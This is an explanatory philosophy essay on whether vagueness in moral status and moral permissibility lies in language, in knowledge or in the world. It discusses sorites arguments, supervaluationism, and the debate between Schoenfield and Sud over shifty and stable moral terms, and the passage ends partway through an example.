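# Is vagueness in moral status a feature of the world or of our language?

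## What is vague moral status, and what could explain it?

A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something or wrong it. Nearly everyone agrees that adult human beings have moral status. People disagree about embryos, animals, ecosystems and much else, and in some of those disagreements one side may be mistaken. But a human fetus midway through development may seem neither clearly to have the moral status of a child nor clearly to lack it, and it is hard to say what further fact about the fetus would settle the question. Philosophers call this kind of unclarity vagueness, and they disagree about whether it comes from our language, the limits of our knowledge, or the world itself.

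Philosophers of language have long argued about vagueness in words such as "bald" and "heap." Vagueness in moral words has received much less attention, even in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and how anyone could know them.

### The child in the incubator

*Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* opens with an example that Dougherty takes from the philosopher David Manley. A zygote, or fertilized egg, gradually grows in an artificial incubator into a child who can survive on her own. Through a strong enough microscope, an observer would see only small events, in which cells multiply and differentiate. At some point, most of us come to assign the developing human a higher moral status than a cat's. Dougherty asks whether it gains that status in one particular millisecond, and whether particular strands of protein must bind before it becomes wrong to end its life rather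 than the cat's.

He then builds an argument with three premises:

- P1: One may terminate the single-cell zygote rather than a cat.
- P2: If one may terminate a being rather than a cat, one may still do so after the being has developed for another millisecond.
- P3: By a continuous process, the zygote will become a three-year-old child.

It follows that one may terminate a three-year-old child rather than a cat. Nobody accepts this, yet each premise has some appeal. P1 appeals to anyone who thinks that a cat, which can suffer, has a stronger claim on us than a single cell, which cannot. (Someone who believes that full moral status begins at conception will reject P1, but fertilization also happens in stages and so invites a similar argument.) P3 is ordinary biology. P2 is appealing because a millisecond of growth changes so little that it hardly seems able to turn a permissible act into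 a grave wrong. The trouble comes from applying P2 repeatedly, since a zygote takes more than a hundred billion milliseconds to become a three-year-old.

An argument of this form is called a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap, because the classic version removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time. A sorites series is a row of cases that runs in tiny steps from one where a term clearly applies to one where it clearly does not.

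The obvious response is to give up P2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* discusses a parallel argument about the word "child," which concludes that a hundred-year-old is a child because a single day never makes a difference. The logician George Boolos observed that there is a separate case against that argument's step premise, because it directly implies absurdities such as "if a one-day-old is a child, so is a hundred-year-old." But denying the premise is awkward too. In classical logic, if it is false that every step preserves childhood, then some step does not, and there is a last day of being a child. Likewise, if P2 is false, there are two stages of the same embryo, a millisecond apart, where one may terminate the embryo rather than a cat at the earlier stage but not at the later. Any account of vagueness has to explain either why this is not so or why it is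 less incredible than it sounds.

### Borderline cases

The stages in the middle of the series are borderline cases, to which a term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A term with borderline cases is vague. Dougherty's non-moral example is Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing his interest in string and is neither clearly a kitten nor clearly not one. This definition doesn't specify why a case is unclear. Schoenfield (2016) uses "borderline case" in this neutral way in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, so that philosophers who disagree about the source of vagueness can still agree on the examples.

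Moral vagueness can arise without a long series of tiny steps. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) describes two patterns. In the first, a morally relevant factor comes in degrees and a threshold determines whether a moral property is present, but no precise degree seems to mark the threshold. The incubator case fits this pattern. In the second, the moral property depends on a cluster of features. Suppose that a morally responsible person, in the paradigm case, is rational, governs herself and can act on moral reasons, and that Jones has only some of these capacities. Jones may be a borderline case of a responsible person even if each capacity is all-or-nothing, because nothing seems to determine which combinations are enough.

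Dougherty's cluster example concerns responsibility, but a similar one is easy to construct for moral status. If full moral status depended on a cluster of traits such as sentience, self-awareness and the capacity to care about things, a being with only some of them could be borderline. Having slightly more of one trait would not obviously make its status clearer, though it might in the incubator example.

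### What vagueness is not

A vague boundary for moral status is different from moral status that comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status*, philosophers who allow degrees usually call the highest one full moral status. A being with full moral status has a very strong claim against interference. One may not kill it even to save several others like it, except perhaps when a very large number of lives is at stake. Beings such as rabbits might have a lower status. According to Timmer, this could mean that the reasons to protect their rights and interests weigh less, or that fewer of their rights and interests count. Neither makes moral status vague, since a rabbit could clearly have a lower status and clearly lack the full one. And a philosopher who thinks that moral status is all or nothing can still find it unclear whether a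 given fetus has it.

The property that confers moral status may also come in degrees, whether or not the status does. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* makes this point about sentience and sophisticated cognitive capacities, and concludes that theorists must justify both which property matters and how much of it is enough. A theorist might propose an exact threshold, which could look arbitrary but would not be vague.

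Treating moral status as a matter of degree does not solve the incubator puzzle either, because it changes which boundary is in question without settling whether that boundary is sharp. Suppose the developing human's moral status rises smoothly from none to full. If its level at each moment is exact, and the cat's level is exact, then the human's status passes the cat's at one exact moment, and there is still a decisive millisecond. If the levels are inexact, it is vague when the human's status passes the cat's.

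Vagueness also differs from ignorance of the facts about a being. A doctor who does not know whether an unresponsive patient can feel pain may be unsure what she owes the patient, but a better brain scan could resolve her doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes borderline cases that are relative to a method of inquiry from absolute ones, which no method could settle. A boy who looks neither clearly obese nor clearly not obese is a relative borderline case if his body mass index settles the question, and an absolute one if no possible measurement could. The entry lists the question of when a fertilized egg develops into a person among those that involve absolute borderline cases. Even if we knew everything about the cells, the nerves and whatever experience the being in the incubator has, its moral status would still seem open.

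### Words, ignorance or the world

Suppose it is borderline whether the being in the incubator has full moral status on day 150 of its development. There are three standard explanations of why this is borderline.

On a semantic account, speakers have never settled whether the phrase "full moral status" applies to such a being. Their usage excludes the zygote and includes the three-year-old, but leaves some cases in between undecided. The being has a definite number of cells and a definite set of capacities. The phrase could stand for any of many similar, exact properties, and nothing determines which. Williams (2008), in *Ontic vagueness and metaphysical indeterminacy*, similarly describes a bluish-green chair whose shade is definite, although the rules for the word "blue" do not cover it.

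On an epistemic account, there is no such gap. Usage and the rest of the facts together fix a sharp boundary, and the being on day 150 falls on one side of it, but we cannot tell which. This ignorance differs from the doctor's because it would remain even if we had complete information about the being's body and mind. Dougherty finds an early version of this view in Samuel Clarke's Boyle Lectures of 1704 and 1705. Clarke compared right and wrong to two colors that differ entirely in kind but blend so gradually that a skilled eye cannot find where one ends. The view is attractive because it keeps ordinary logic intact, but the epistemicist has to accept that the decisive millisecond is real and hidden from us.

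On a worldly account, which many authors call "ontic" or "metaphysical," it can be unsettled whether a being has full moral status even if the phrase "full moral status" picks out a property and we know everything there is to know. Dougherty notes that a perfectly precise language would then be too precise to describe the world, and a complete description would need some imprecise terms.

These explanations apply to particular cases, so a philosopher need not choose one for all vagueness. She might give a semantic account of "kitten" and a worldly account of moral status. Williams adds that nobody has shown the list to be complete, and that a single case may have more than one source of vagueness.

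### How "status or no status" can be true

The semantic account seems to conflict with the law of excluded middle, which implies that a being either has full moral status or does not. How can that be true if neither "the being has full moral status" nor "the being does not have full moral status" is true?

The usual answer relies on precisifications, which are admissible ways of making a vague word precise. Each one has to respect conceptual truths and the clear cases, so none may leave out three-year-old children. It also has to keep the order of the series, so if the being qualifies on day 150, it qualifies on day 151 too. To pick arbitrary numbers, one precisification might place the start of full moral status at day 120 and another at day 180. Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, summarize the resulting semantic view as holding that a claim is indefinite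 when it is true on some interpretations that fit the clear cases and the conceptual truths, and false on others.

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) argues that a borderline sentence is neither true nor false. Making a sentence more precise should preserve any truth value it already has. We could make a borderline sentence more precise in a way that makes it true or in a way that makes it false, so it had neither value to begin with. On this view, called supervaluationism, a sentence is true without qualification only if it is true on every precisification (every way of making it precise), and false only if it is false on every one.

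| Sentence | If status starts at day 120 | If status starts at day 180 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 150 the being has full moral status | True | False | Neither |
| On day 150 the being does not have full moral status | False | True | Neither |
| On day 150 it either has full moral status or does not | True | True | True |
| There is a first day on which it has full moral status | True | True | True |

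The third sentence is true because each precisification makes one half of it true, though which half varies between precisifications. The fourth bears on the sorites. Every precisification draws a line somewhere, so it is true that there is a first day, but it is not true of any particular day that it is the first. The same holds for milliseconds. A supervaluationist can therefore reject P2 without accepting that any particular millisecond is decisive, and can explain that P2 is appealing because no one can point to a step at which it is plainly false. Many people find this hard to accept, since "there is a first day" seems to imply that some particular day is the first.

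Semantic, epistemic and worldly accounts of vagueness can all accept that a being either has moral status or lacks it. Epistemicists need no special machinery to do so, and Barnes and Williams develop a fully classical logic for worldly indeterminacy. So whether a theory accepts this disjunction is a poor guide to where it locates the vagueness.

### Barnes's test and robust moral realism

Elizabeth Barnes has proposed a better guide, which Schoenfield adopts: vagueness is worldly if it would remain for speakers who know everything and speak a perfect language. Such a language contains exactly the predicates needed to describe, completely and accurately, how things fundamentally are. "Bald" would presumably not be among them. The speakers could state the position of each hair on a man's head and leave nothing out, and the question of whether he is bald would never come up. In a related test,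 Barnes and Williams make everything representational in a sentence precise and ask whether any unclarity other than ignorance might be left.

Barnes's test also gives some reason to think the three explanations are exhaustive. Schoenfield reasons that if vagueness would vanish for all-knowing speakers of a perfect language, then we presumably have it because our language or our knowledge is imperfect, though she grants that it might be a mixture of the two. The test does not show that any vagueness is in the world. Keil (2013), in *Introduction*, recounts that Bertrand Russell, Michael Dummett and David Lewis all denied that the idea of a vague world even makes sense.

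Whether vagueness in moral status is a feature of the world or of our language depends on whether a perfect language would have moral words, and that depends on what morality is. "Moral realism" often covers any view on which moral judgments aim to fit the facts and some of them succeed. Robust moral realism is a stronger view, which holds that moral truths are necessary. If it is wrong to kill a being exactly like this one in circumstances exactly like these, it could not have been permissible. Robust moral realism also holds that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world and exist however we conceive of them. Schoenfield takes this second claim from Dougherty's *Vague Value*.

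A robust realist cannot treat "full moral status" as most of us treat "bald." If moral properties are part of how things fundamentally are, a description that left them out would be incomplete, so the perfect language must have words for them. Schoenfield argues that those words would have borderline cases, because neither our language nor our ignorance can explain moral vagueness if robust realism is true.

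## Why might the vagueness not lie in our words?

Schoenfield argues that if robust moral realism is true and there is any moral vagueness, then that vagueness is in the world. She does not set out to prove either condition, so a philosopher who rejects robust realism, or who thinks that no moral question is vague, can accept her thesis and still deny that the world is vague. She argues by elimination, ruling out the semantic and epistemic explanations of moral vagueness that a robust realist might give. She gives most of her attention to the semantic explanation, and her main objection to the epistemic one builds on that discussion.

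### Three series of acts

Schoenfield works with three examples. In Diversions, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or 31, or 32. In Abortions, Cheryl is pregnant, and she and her partner realize that having the baby would make them miss a vacation with friends. Missing it would not greatly harm their lives, but on balance they would rather not have the child. Schoenfield takes an abortion for this reason to be permissible after one day and impermissible after nine months, and asks about day 150, day 151 and the hours between. In Amputations, one may not cut off a person's arm to save one other life but may do so to save a billion, and no particular number of lives seems to be the minimum needed.

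Many readers will dispute at least one of these verdicts, particularly those about abortion. But Schoenfield needs only the weaker claim that most plausible moral theories leave some acts neither clearly permissible nor clearly impermissible.

The source of this vagueness matters for ethics. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results than the alternatives. A deontologist who allows an exception when enough lives are at stake seems to need a threshold, and Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander have objected that any threshold would be arbitrary. Schoenfield suggests that if moral vagueness is worldly, it is no longer clear that a threshold exists. (On the classical logic that Barnes and Williams develop, there would still be a smallest sufficient number of lives, but nothing would settle which number it is.)

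### Precise properties and an undecided word

A shorter argument may seem to establish Schoenfield's conclusion. If moral properties are part of the world's basic structure, and moral words are vague, then that structure seems to be vague too. Sud's *Vague Naturalness as Ersatz Metaphysical Vagueness* describes this as a popular pattern of argument in metaphysics. It depends on the claim that three things cannot all be true: that it is vague whether something has a certain property, that the property belongs to the world's basic structure, and that the world contains no vagueness.

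A defender of the semantic account can resist the short argument by denying that "permissible" stands for one such property. Perhaps the world contains many moral properties, each with an exact boundary, and English speakers have never settled which of them "permissible" refers to. A perfect language would also have moral words, but each would have exact conditions of use, so only our word would be vague. Schoenfield has to show that a realist cannot combine precise moral properties with a vague moral word in this way.

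Her case depends on what the word "permissible" would mean if people used it slightly differently. She imagines a community called Liberal, whose members live and speak as we do except that they apply "permissible" a little more freely. Suppose we firmly call it impermissible to look away for 50 seconds in Darryl's situation, and they firmly call it permissible. When one of them says "A 50-second diversion is permissible," is the sentence true?

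The term "permissible" is shifty if slight changes in usage would change its reference, and stable otherwise. Schoenfield calls stable terms "rigid," but Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, prefers "stable" because the philosopher Saul Kripke had already given "rigid" another meaning. A term must be either shifty or stable, so if neither option works for a realist, no purely semantic account does.

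### If "permissible" is shifty

On the shifty view, Darryl speaks falsely when he says that he may look away for 50 seconds, and his counterpart in Liberal speaks truly when he says the same words. A moral realist cannot explain this by saying that the counterpart really may look away for longer. Local custom can affect some duties, for example by determining what counts as rude, but for a realist, a community cannot make an act permissible merely by approving of it. The two men must therefore mean slightly different things, and "permissible" in Liberal must stand for a slightly different property, one that a 50-second diversion has. This is consistent with the letter of realism, because the diversion is still impermissible, in our sense of the word, in both parks.

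The view that the vagueness lies in our words runs into trouble when someone has to decide what to do. Schoenfield imagines Cheryl and her partner agonizing over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how people in their community use the word "permissible." Cheryl and her partner are expert philosophers of language, who can work out from facts about usage which sentences containing vague words are true. They find that every way of making "permissible" precise that is consistent with their community's usage counts the abortion as permissible. They conclude that it is permissible, and they are relieved.

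If "permissible" is shifty, the couple's reasoning looks sound. Small facts about usage determine what the word refers to, so an expert with enough data can work out whether it applies to the abortion. And if "permissible," as Cheryl uses it, applies to an act, then the act is permissible. Yet it is very hard to believe that the couple could settle whether the abortion is permissible by studying how their neighbors talk.

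On the shifty view, the abortion would have been just as permissible if the neighbors had talked differently, although people would have used the word "permissible" for something else. The view therefore does not imply that the neighbors have made the abortion permissible. Schoenfield instead finds it implausible that linguistic data could be the evidence that Cheryl was missing.

The abortion in this story turns out to be clearly permissible, but the case still bears on borderline cases, because if reference depends on fine details of usage, people will sometimes be unsure about cases that usage has settled. The survey could also have shown that usage leaves day 150 open. Dougherty considers someone who must decide about a nineteen-week fetus and accepts that the conventions for "permissible" do not determine whether the word applies. He doubts that this would relieve her anxiety, because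 she still has to decide what to do. The moral question therefore seems to remain whether or not usage settles how the word applies.

Words such as "red" and "bald" are different. Someone who has looked at a Kidd's Orange Red apple and measured how it reflects light may still not know whether to call it red, but this is unlikely to trouble her. If she insisted on an answer, she could sensibly survey how people use "red". The same goes for a man who is borderline bald.

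Dougherty notes that a borderline color can cause practical trouble. Someone told to "bring the red object" cannot comply if there are two objects and both are borderline red. But she need only recognize that the order was bad, like driving directions that leave out a turn. Cheryl's problem does not come from a badly worded instruction.

Some theories of vagueness tie truth even more closely to speakers. Diana Raffman holds that the truth of a sentence containing a vague word depends largely on how the speaker judges the case at that moment. Crispin Wright holds that our practice determines whether such sentences are true. Schoenfield points out that a realist cannot accept either view about morality, since realists think people can be wrong even when they judge sincerely and agree with everyone around them. Wright limits his arguments to words such as "red," "bald" and "heap."

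### Could the survey matter after all?

On the shifty view, survey data would settle Cheryl's question because her neighbors' usage helps fix what her word refers to. This would be true even if their moral opinions were worthless as evidence. The survey might also bear on her question as moral testimony. If most people call an abortion at 150 days permissible, perhaps they have noticed something that she has missed. Philosophers disagree about how far anyone may rely on such testimony, but the shifty view does not use the survey in this way.

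Matti Eklund asked Schoenfield whether every theory has the same problem. An act is permissible if and only if the sentence "It is permissible" is true of it. So on any theory, someone who learned exactly what "permissible" refers to could work out which acts are permissible. Schoenfield replies that if the word is stable, that person could not learn what it refers to from facts about usage alone. They would also need to know which property best suits the word's role in practical reasoning, or which of the candidate properties marks a real moral division in the world. Those are substantive discoveries about morality, so it isn't odd that they would settle a moral question.

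The problem also does not arise if the reference of "permissible" changes only with large changes in usage. Schoenfield imagines a German speaker who knows no English and wonders whether an abortion is permissible. The anthropologist tells her that the abortion does not fall under the English word "permissible", but this does not help her, because for all she knows the word refers to zebras. Cheryl, by contrast, already knows roughly what the word refers to. On the shifty view, she is choosing among candidates that differ only slightly, and the survey can remove her remaining doubt.

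Some critics reject a different step in the argument, the assumption that linguistic data can establish whether a particular act falls under "permissible." Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, says this assumption is unsupported. Wen finds one version of the objection in Hawthorne, who distinguishes knowing which property a word picks out from knowing whether a given act has that property. Another comes from Ali Abasnezhad, who denies that linguistic data must determine whether an act falls under a term.

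Hawthorne's distinction is sound. A person can know exactly which property "gold" refers to and not know whether her ring is gold. How much the distinction helps the shifty view depends on how usage determines which property a moral word refers to. On the simplest version, this depends only on which acts speakers apply the word to. An expert who found that the usage data fit only properties with cutoffs after day 150 would then know that Cheryl's abortion falls on the permissible side. If something besides usage helps determine the property, the data alone may not be enough for the expert to know this, and Schoenfield's argument is weaker.

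The shifty view has another problem, which does not depend on the anthropologist. If "permissible" refers to a different property in Liberal, then we do not disagree with the members of Liberal when we call a 50-second diversion impermissible and they call it permissible. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons had already raised a similar problem with imaginary communities called moral twin earths. Sud, who accepts that moral words are stable, relies on such a case. His twins blame people for doing what they call "wrong," just as we do, but they apply the word to a slightly different class of acts. Intuitively, their word means the same as ours, and they disagree with us about which acts are wrong. If they instead used "bald" more generously than we do, it would seem natural to say that their word covered more people.

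### If "permissible" is stable

On the stable view, Darryl's counterpart says something false, even if his community confidently agrees with him. This avoids the problem with the survey. But most vague words are shifty, meaning that their reference changes with usage. If everyone applied "red" to slightly more shades, the word would cover slightly more shades. Defenders of the stable view therefore need to explain what keeps the reference of "permissible" the same when usage changes.

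One possible explanation is reference magnetism, the view that a word tends to refer to the most natural of the properties that fit its use. In the sense David Lewis made standard, a natural property marks a real division among things, whatever concepts people have. Dougherty's example is "orangutan," a word whose use roughly fits several slightly different groups of animals. If exactly one of these groups is a real biological kind, the word refers to that kind, even though our use alone did not single it out.

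Sud states a simple version of the view, on which words refer to the properties that score best overall on naturalness and on fit with what speakers are disposed to say. Suppose people began to apply "electron" to a slightly different class of objects. Some other property would then fit their usage a little better, but being an electron is so much more natural than its rivals that the word could still refer to electrons.

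A robust realist can apply this to morality, since she already believes that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world. If one property of permissibility is much more natural than its neighbors, both we and the members of Liberal refer to it. But on a semantic account, a word is vague only if it has several candidate referents and nothing decides between them. "Permissible" would refer to one precise property, so it would not be semantically vague, though the property's boundary might be hard to find.

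Dougherty describes how a word could have several equally natural candidates for what it refers to. Imagine Jasmine, a great ape who is an ancestor of every living orangutan but differs slightly from them genetically. A group of red-haired apes that includes Jasmine may be just as natural as an otherwise identical group without her, and both are far more natural than an artificial kind such as harpsichords. If our conventions do not favor either group, nothing settles which of them "orangutan" refers to. Dougherty suggests that a robust realist could say the same about ethical kinds, since several slightly different classes of acts might mark equally important divisions. He cites Richard Boyd, who takes "morally good" to refer to a cluster of things that serve human needs and thinks such clusters have indeterminate boundaries.

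Schoenfield tests the proposal on Diversions. Let P30 be the property that a diversion like Darryl's has if it lasts no more than 30 seconds, P31 the property it has if it lasts no more than 31 seconds, and so on up to P40. Suppose all eleven are equally natural. Schoenfield asks whether a community's usage can narrow the range of properties among which its word's meaning is unsettled.

Suppose it can. Then two communities, A and B, could have slightly different habits. People in A consistently refuse to call diversions of more than 35 seconds "permissible," so their word is undecided only between P30 and P35. People in B consistently call diversions of up to 35 seconds "permissible," so their word is undecided only between P35 and P40.

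| Community | Does "permissible" apply to a 33-second diversion? | Does "permissible" apply to a 37-second diversion? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Unsettled | No |
| B | Yes | Unsettled |

A small difference in usage has changed what "permissible" refers to, so the word is shifty after all. A father who did not know whether his community was more like A or B could ask the anthropologist, and might learn from her data that it is permissible to look away for 33 seconds.

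Sud explains why reference magnetism cannot prevent this. When several candidates are equally natural, any difference in how well they fit usage will break the tie. Suppose, using invented scores, that each candidate gets 10 for naturalness and 5 for fit. If a change in usage raises the fit of P30 through P35 to 5.1, those six now score higher than the other five. Giving naturalness more weight would not help, because all eleven are equally natural.

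Suppose instead that usage cannot narrow the range. Then even if everyone firmly refused to call a 40-second diversion permissible, it would still be unsettled whether the word referred to P40. Schoenfield objects that this commits the realist to worldly vagueness. If complete agreement about every case would not make the word precise, it is hard to see how speakers could, and this seems to hold for speakers of a perfect language too. She also objects that reference magnetism does not work this way. It shifts reference from less natural properties to more natural ones. If a community's usage already matched a perfectly natural property, magnetism would not make the word refer indeterminately to other properties that fit that usage less well.

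Delia Graff Fara and Agustín Rayo suggest a different reason why a vague word might not be shifty. On their accounts, the truth of a sentence with a vague word depends mainly on the speaker's purposes. If a woman describes her neighbor as "tall" so that a friend can pick him out of a crowd, it is enough for the word to distinguish him from the people around him. Small differences in how the wider community uses "tall" may not matter. Schoenfield doubts that this can explain the stability of "permissible." People usually care about tallness because it helps them learn something else, such as which man is the neighbor, but they often just want to know whether an act is permissible.

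### The role of moral words in practical reasoning

Conceptual role semantics offers another explanation of stability. Chrisman's *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics* describes it as explaining the meaning of terms by their roles in our practice of talking about the world and what to do in it. For example, anyone who understands "and" will infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold," and will infer the longer sentence from its two halves. On this approach, "and" stands for whatever makes those inferences valid, so people could often be wrong about the weather without changing what "and" means.

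Wedgwood (2001), in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, applies the idea to ethics. He argues that a moral term's role in practical reasoning gives the term its meaning and determines which property or relation, if any, it stands for. Schoenfield focuses on Wedgwood's treatment of "better than," in the sense in which one course of action is, all things considered, better than another for a certain person to do at a certain time. The characteristic inference goes from accepting "It is better for me to do x than y" to preferring x to y.

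This inference ends in a preference, which is neither true nor false, so it cannot be valid in the usual sense of preserving truth. Wedgwood instead calls it valid if it preserves correctness, and a preference is correct if the goals of practical reason permit it. "Better than" then refers to the relation that necessarily holds between x and y exactly when it is correct for the person to prefer x to y and a mistake to prefer y to x.

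On this account, "better than" is stable. If the members of Liberal use it to guide their preferences as we do, it refers to the same relation in both communities, even if they apply it to slightly different cases. What they call "better" does not affect which preferences are correct. In *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2003) doubt that an action-guiding role is enough to determine a genuine property. They argue that, on one reading of what Wedgwood requires of a competent speaker, his account does not justify assigning any normative property to the word. Without relying on this objection, Schoenfield asks where the vagueness would come from if the account worked.

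"Better than" has borderline cases too. It is not better to amputate someone's arm than to let one other person die, but it may well be better than letting a billion people die, and the change does not seem to come at any exact number of deaths. This could be because it is unsettled which inferences make up the role of "better". Perhaps nothing settles whether the word has an objective sense or a subjective one, which takes account of the agent's ignorance of the facts. But choosing the subjective sense would still not give speakers an exact number. Schoenfield therefore turns to the other possibility, that it is indeterminate which relation makes the inferences valid.

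She argues from two premises that this would be worldly vagueness:

- Premise A: A robust realist who accepts conceptual role semantics should think that a perfect language has words for the properties and relations that make the rules of practical reasoning valid.
- Premise B: If it is indeterminate which properties and relations these are, and a perfect language has words for them, then some words in a perfect language lack precise conditions of application.

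Premise A combines the robust realist's view that a perfect language must have moral words with the conceptual role semanticist's view that moral properties and relations are those that make the rules valid. Premise B is plausible because if the word for "better than" in a perfect language referred to one precise relation, that relation would be the one that makes the rules valid, so it would not be indeterminate which relation does so. Together, the premises imply that if it is indeterminate what makes the rules valid, a perfect language has vague words. Its speakers could know everything and still face borderline cases, so by Barnes's test the vagueness is worldly.

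A conceptual role semanticist might try to keep the perfect language precise by saying that its word for "better than" refers to one precise relation, even though it is indeterminate whether that relation makes the rules valid. Schoenfield replies that something would then have to select this relation from the many similar ones. The rules cannot select it, because it is indeterminate which relation makes them valid. If usage selects it, a slightly different usage would select a different relation, and the word would be shifty.

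This argument does not rule out the view that moral vagueness is both semantic and worldly. On that view, it is indeterminate what "better than" refers to, but only because the world does not settle which relation makes the rules valid. Schoenfield therefore argues only against purely semantic accounts, on which only our words are vague. She notes that Barnes expects almost any plausible example of worldly vagueness to involve semantic vagueness too.

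Sud points out that Schoenfield overlooks ties, in which several relations satisfy the requirements of the word's role equally well. Wedgwood's definition seems to rule out ties, since any two relations that necessarily hold exactly when a preference is correct will hold in the same cases. But on Sud's version of the theory, a word refers to whatever makes the inferences drawn with it most rational, and ties are possible. He thinks a realist can use this version to give a purely semantic account of the vagueness. He also objects that Schoenfield wrongly assumes that moral words in a perfect language would get their meanings in the same way as moral words in English.

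### What Schoenfield concedes

Schoenfield does not claim to have ruled out every alternative to worldly vagueness. Some feature of our language or knowledge that nobody has yet identified might explain moral vagueness, and all-knowing speakers of a perfect language might lack it. She argues only against the kinds of account common in the literature, and she invites anyone seeking a new one to consider whether it needs the features those accounts rely on, such as shifty reference. Her conclusion also depends on her argument against epistemic accounts, which *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* disputes.

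Schoenfield also offers no positive defense of worldly vagueness, and she does not answer the well-known arguments against it by Gareth Evans, David Lewis and Mark Sainsbury. Readers persuaded by those arguments can instead conclude that if none of the three explanations is acceptable to a robust realist, and there is no fourth, then either robust realism is false or there is no moral vagueness. Schoenfield accepts the worldly explanation because she finds robust realism plausible and is not much troubled by worldly vagueness.

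## Can a moral realist still place the vagueness in our words?

Moral words seem to keep their reference when people apply them a little differently, and they also have borderline cases. Sud accepts both points and thinks they challenge the realist to find a metasemantic theory (a theory of what makes a word refer to what it does) on which moral words are stable in this way but their vagueness comes entirely from language. He thinks that conceptual role semantics meets the challenge and that a robust realist can accept it. If he is right, the stability of moral words gives a realist no reason to believe that the world is vague.

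Sud sets epistemic accounts aside and describes a consistent set of views on which moral vagueness is semantic. This is enough to block Schoenfield's argument by elimination, although Sud does not try to prove that moral vagueness is semantic.

### Two ways to be stable and two ways to be vague

A word can be stable because other factors outweigh usage, as naturalness does for "electron." Sud calls this the trumping strategy. On his other strategy, impotence, the things people apply a word to have no influence on its reference. Other features of its use may still matter, such as the conclusions people draw from sentences that contain it.

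For a vague word, stability also requires that the word keep the same range of candidate referents when people apply it slightly differently. If such a change removed some candidates, the word would be shifty, even if it remained vague.

Vague reference can also arise in two ways. Several candidates may tie, as when P30 through P40 are equally natural and fit usage equally well. Or it may be unsettled which candidate meets the criterion for being the referent. Sud calls this indeterminate satisfaction. Suppose that "Kilimanjaro" refers to whatever piece of rock someone pointed out when naming the mountain. If it is unsettled which piece they pointed out, it is unsettled what the name refers to. The imprecision may lie in the phrase "pointed out," so the mountain itself need not be vague. David Lewis noticed something similar in his theory of reference, which gives no exact rule for weighing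 naturalness against fit with usage.

The two distinctions give four combinations:

| | Several candidates tie | It is unsettled which candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Other factors outweigh usage | Shifty, because a small change in usage breaks the tie | Possibly stable, if the winner always wins by a wide margin |
| Usage has no influence | Stable and vague | Stable and vague |

Schoenfield's objection to reference magnetism applies to the top left combination, and Sud's solution uses the bottom row. Sud does not develop the top right combination, but he has suggested elsewhere that "perfectly natural" may itself be semantically vague. Suppose P30 is far more natural than its rivals on one way of making "natural" precise, and P31 is far more natural on another. A slight change in usage would not overturn either result, so both would remain candidate meanings of "permissible". A robust realist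 would then have to say that her own term for the deepest divisions in reality is imprecise.

### Wrong1 and wrong2

On Sud's version of conceptual role semantics, a word refers to whatever makes the core inferences drawn with it most rational. He follows Williams's later work on moral terms in connecting "wrong" with blame. People who judge an act wrong typically go on to blame whoever did it. This would be a poor inference if "wrong" meant "disapproved of by Donald Trump," since his disapproval is not in itself much of a reason to blame anyone. The inference is a good one if "wrong" refers to wrongness, so on this theory that is what the word refers to.

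Suppose it is borderline whether one may amputate a bystander's arm to save five people. Suppose also that there are two precise properties, wrong1 and wrong2, and that the amputation has only the first. To use invented thresholds, such an amputation is wrong1 if it saves five people or fewer, and wrong2 if it saves four or fewer. Which property, as the referent of "wrong," makes it most rational to infer that the person who amputates deserves blame?

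Sud finds it incredible that either inference is determinately more rational than the other. Either both are as rational as possible, in which case the two properties tie, or it is unsettled which is more rational. Both possibilities leave it unsettled which property "wrong" refers to. (If the two inferences are instead "on a par" in Ruth Chang's sense, meaning comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good, Sud would let a word refer to any property that no rival beats. That would produce a tie as well.)

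The reference of "wrong" is also stable. If the members of a community firmly called the amputation wrong, then according to reference magnetism their usage would slightly favor wrong1 and so break a tie. On Sud's theory it would not, because which acts people call "wrong" plays no part in fixing the word's reference. The members would still blame people for what they call wrong, just as we do, so their word would have the same two candidate referents as ours. Whether the amputation is wrong would therefore remain unsettled even if they all agreed that it is. This should not surprise a realist, who already denies that agreement makes a moral claim true.

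The theory is less secure in its use of "rational." If it is unsettled which inference is more rational, Schoenfield could ask whether that is because rationality itself has no sharp boundaries. Sud answers that the word "rational" or the word "blame" may be semantically vague. He says he may assume this because he only needs a consistent position, and an opponent who insisted that vagueness about rationality must be in the world would beg the question. This is a fair defense of consistency, but a realist about rationality would still need to explain how "rational" can be both stable and vague, presumably by applying the same theory again to rational1, rational2 and so on.

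If the candidates tie, the theory does not need "rational" to be vague. It does need the claim that blaming people for acts that are wrong1 is exactly as rational as blaming them for acts that are wrong2, which is a claim about when blame is appropriate. Väyrynen argues more generally that some views about normative vagueness, and some about how normative words refer, carry commitments about what is right and wrong. Sud's theory seems to be an example. Schoenfield mentions a form of utilitarianism that always requires people to maximize pleasure and leaves no vagueness about which acts do so. Its supporters would presumably deny that wrong1 and wrong2 justify blame equally well.

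### Elecuarks, quartons and unspoken languages

Schoenfield has a reply to any account of this kind. Her premises A and B imply that if it is unsettled which properties make the rules of practical reasoning valid, then a perfect language has vague moral words, and the vagueness is worldly by Barnes's test. Sud answers that Schoenfield's version of the test classifies too much as worldly vagueness.

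He imagines a language with the invented words "elecuark" and "quarton." Its inventors stipulate that one word refers to the property of being an electron and the other to the property of being a quark, but they never say which is which. Both properties are fundamental, so this is a fundamental language, Sud's name for a perfect language. Yet the claim that a certain electron is an elecuark is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Nobody would conclude that the electron is vague, because the claim is unclear only because the inventors didn't finish defining their words.

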